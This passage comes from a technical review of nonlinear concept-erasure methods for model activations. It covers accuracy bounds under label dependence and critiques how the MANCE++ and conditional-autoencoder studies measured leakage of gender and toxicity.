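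If no method of any kind passes a bound calculated from the labels, the cause is the dependence limit. For two equally common target values, the bound is simple. Let D be the difference between the two groups in how common the control label is. In the nurse and surgeon example, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, so D = 0.8. If no classifier can guess the target from the edited activations with accuracy above 1/2 + ℓ, then no classifier can predict the control with accuracy above

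1 − D/2 + ℓ

The earlier argument about tweets and dialect extends to incomplete erasure. If a profession classifier labels a share q₁ of the women and q₂ of the men as nurses, someone can guess gender from its answers alone with accuracy 1/2 + |q₁ − q₂|/2. The two shares can now differ by up to 2ℓ instead of having to be equal, so the minimum average error falls from D/2 to D/2 − ℓ.

In the example, each point of gender leakage raises the 60% limit on profession accuracy by at most one point. The bound can also be used to check the probes. If a study of these data reported 75% accuracy for profession and chance accuracy for gender, its gender probe would have missed some gender information, because gender could be predicted from the profession classifier's outputs with at least 65% accuracy.

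A method may stay below the bound because the original activations contained too little information about the control to reach it, rather than because of a geometric limit.

Real concepts depend on more than one control, which makes the bound harder to calculate. Simai and colleagues sorted their prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. An edit that fully preserves topic must leave toxicity at least that predictable. When they replaced Qwen's activations with the autoencoder's output, a new probe still predicted toxicity with 77.1% accuracy. Topic does not account for all of this leakage, although other content worth keeping may also predict toxicity.

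Redundancy shows up differently. Probes at the edited location fail, but the concept survives at another token or reappears in a later layer.

### MANCE++ and the conditional autoencoder

The table applies the seven tests to the two most developed claims of nonlinear erasure. "Passed" means the study ran the test and its claim held up.

| Test | MANCE++ | Conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of probe | Not tested | Failed on one dataset |
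| Random or matched edits | Not tested | Passed for steering, not tested for erasure |
| Strongly correlated controls | Passed | Passed in a simulation |
| Equal effect on the target | Passed in an equivalent form | Passed |
| Inputs with and without the target | Not tested | Not tested |
| New data distribution | Not tested | Not tested |
| Output after later layers | Not tested | Not tested |

Avitan and colleagues measured leakage with one kind of probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units trained for at most 200 steps. The network that guided the erasure had 512 hidden units and trained for 800 steps. Using a weaker probe for measuring than for erasing can make leakage look smaller than it is. The tests on faces also had little statistical power because each used only 300 test images. For a balanced attribute, a single accuracy test would detect leakage 80% of the time only if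 the leakage reached about 7 percentage points. Averages over 40 attributes are more precise.

For the autoencoder, Simai and colleagues used a stronger network with five hidden layers, trained it three times and kept the highest accuracy. With a nearest-neighbours probe, they found a small amount of dialect leakage, which is enough to refute the claim of complete erasure.

The version of MANCE++ without the manifold constraint still follows the probe's gradient, so it is not a random control. Simai and colleagues used a better-matched control for steering. They encoded and decoded Qwen's activations with a 2,048-dimensional code without changing the concept, which lowered toxicity only from 0.163 to 0.145. Changing the concept as well lowered it to 0.050, so reconstruction error explains little of the effect.

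Both studies included controls that depend on the target. Before making any edits, Avitan and colleagues used correlations in the training labels to choose their facial attributes. Simai and colleagues varied the dependence systematically only in their simulation.

Avitan and colleagues compared methods at equal damage to the controls. This works as well as comparing them at equal leakage if every method covers the same settings, but the averages for different methods sometimes come from different settings, so they are not exactly comparable. The autoencoder study compared profession accuracy at nearly equal gender accuracy. It reported the best of five training runs for every method, which probably makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

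In both studies, the training and test examples came from the same datasets. Neither study separated inputs that express the target from inputs that give no clue to it, such as biographies with no sign of gender. The autoencoder changed the output of running models, but the edit came after the last layer, where no later attention could restore the concept. The edit also changed the output without fully erasing the concept. When Simai and colleagues replaced Llama 2 7B's final activation, the model favoured words for the new gender in 99.2% of cases, but a new probe still identified the original gender 63.3% of the time, down from 78.1%.

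The results do not show that either method passed a geometric limit, because no one measured the best trade-off linear edits can achieve between control accuracy and leakage to nonlinear probes. INLP's average leakage in the text experiments fell only from 14.1 to 13.6 points as the permitted loss of control accuracy rose from 1 to 10 points. INLP targets only linear probes, so it does not use the extra allowance to reduce what nonlinear probes can recover. LEACE also falls short of the best trade-off, because with a permitted loss of 5 points it left 18.6 points of leakage, and deleting two more directions reduced this to 8.9 while keeping the combined edit affine. Training higher-rank affine edits against the same nonlinear probes, with the same limits on damage, would show how much of the remaining leakage only a nonlinear method can remove.
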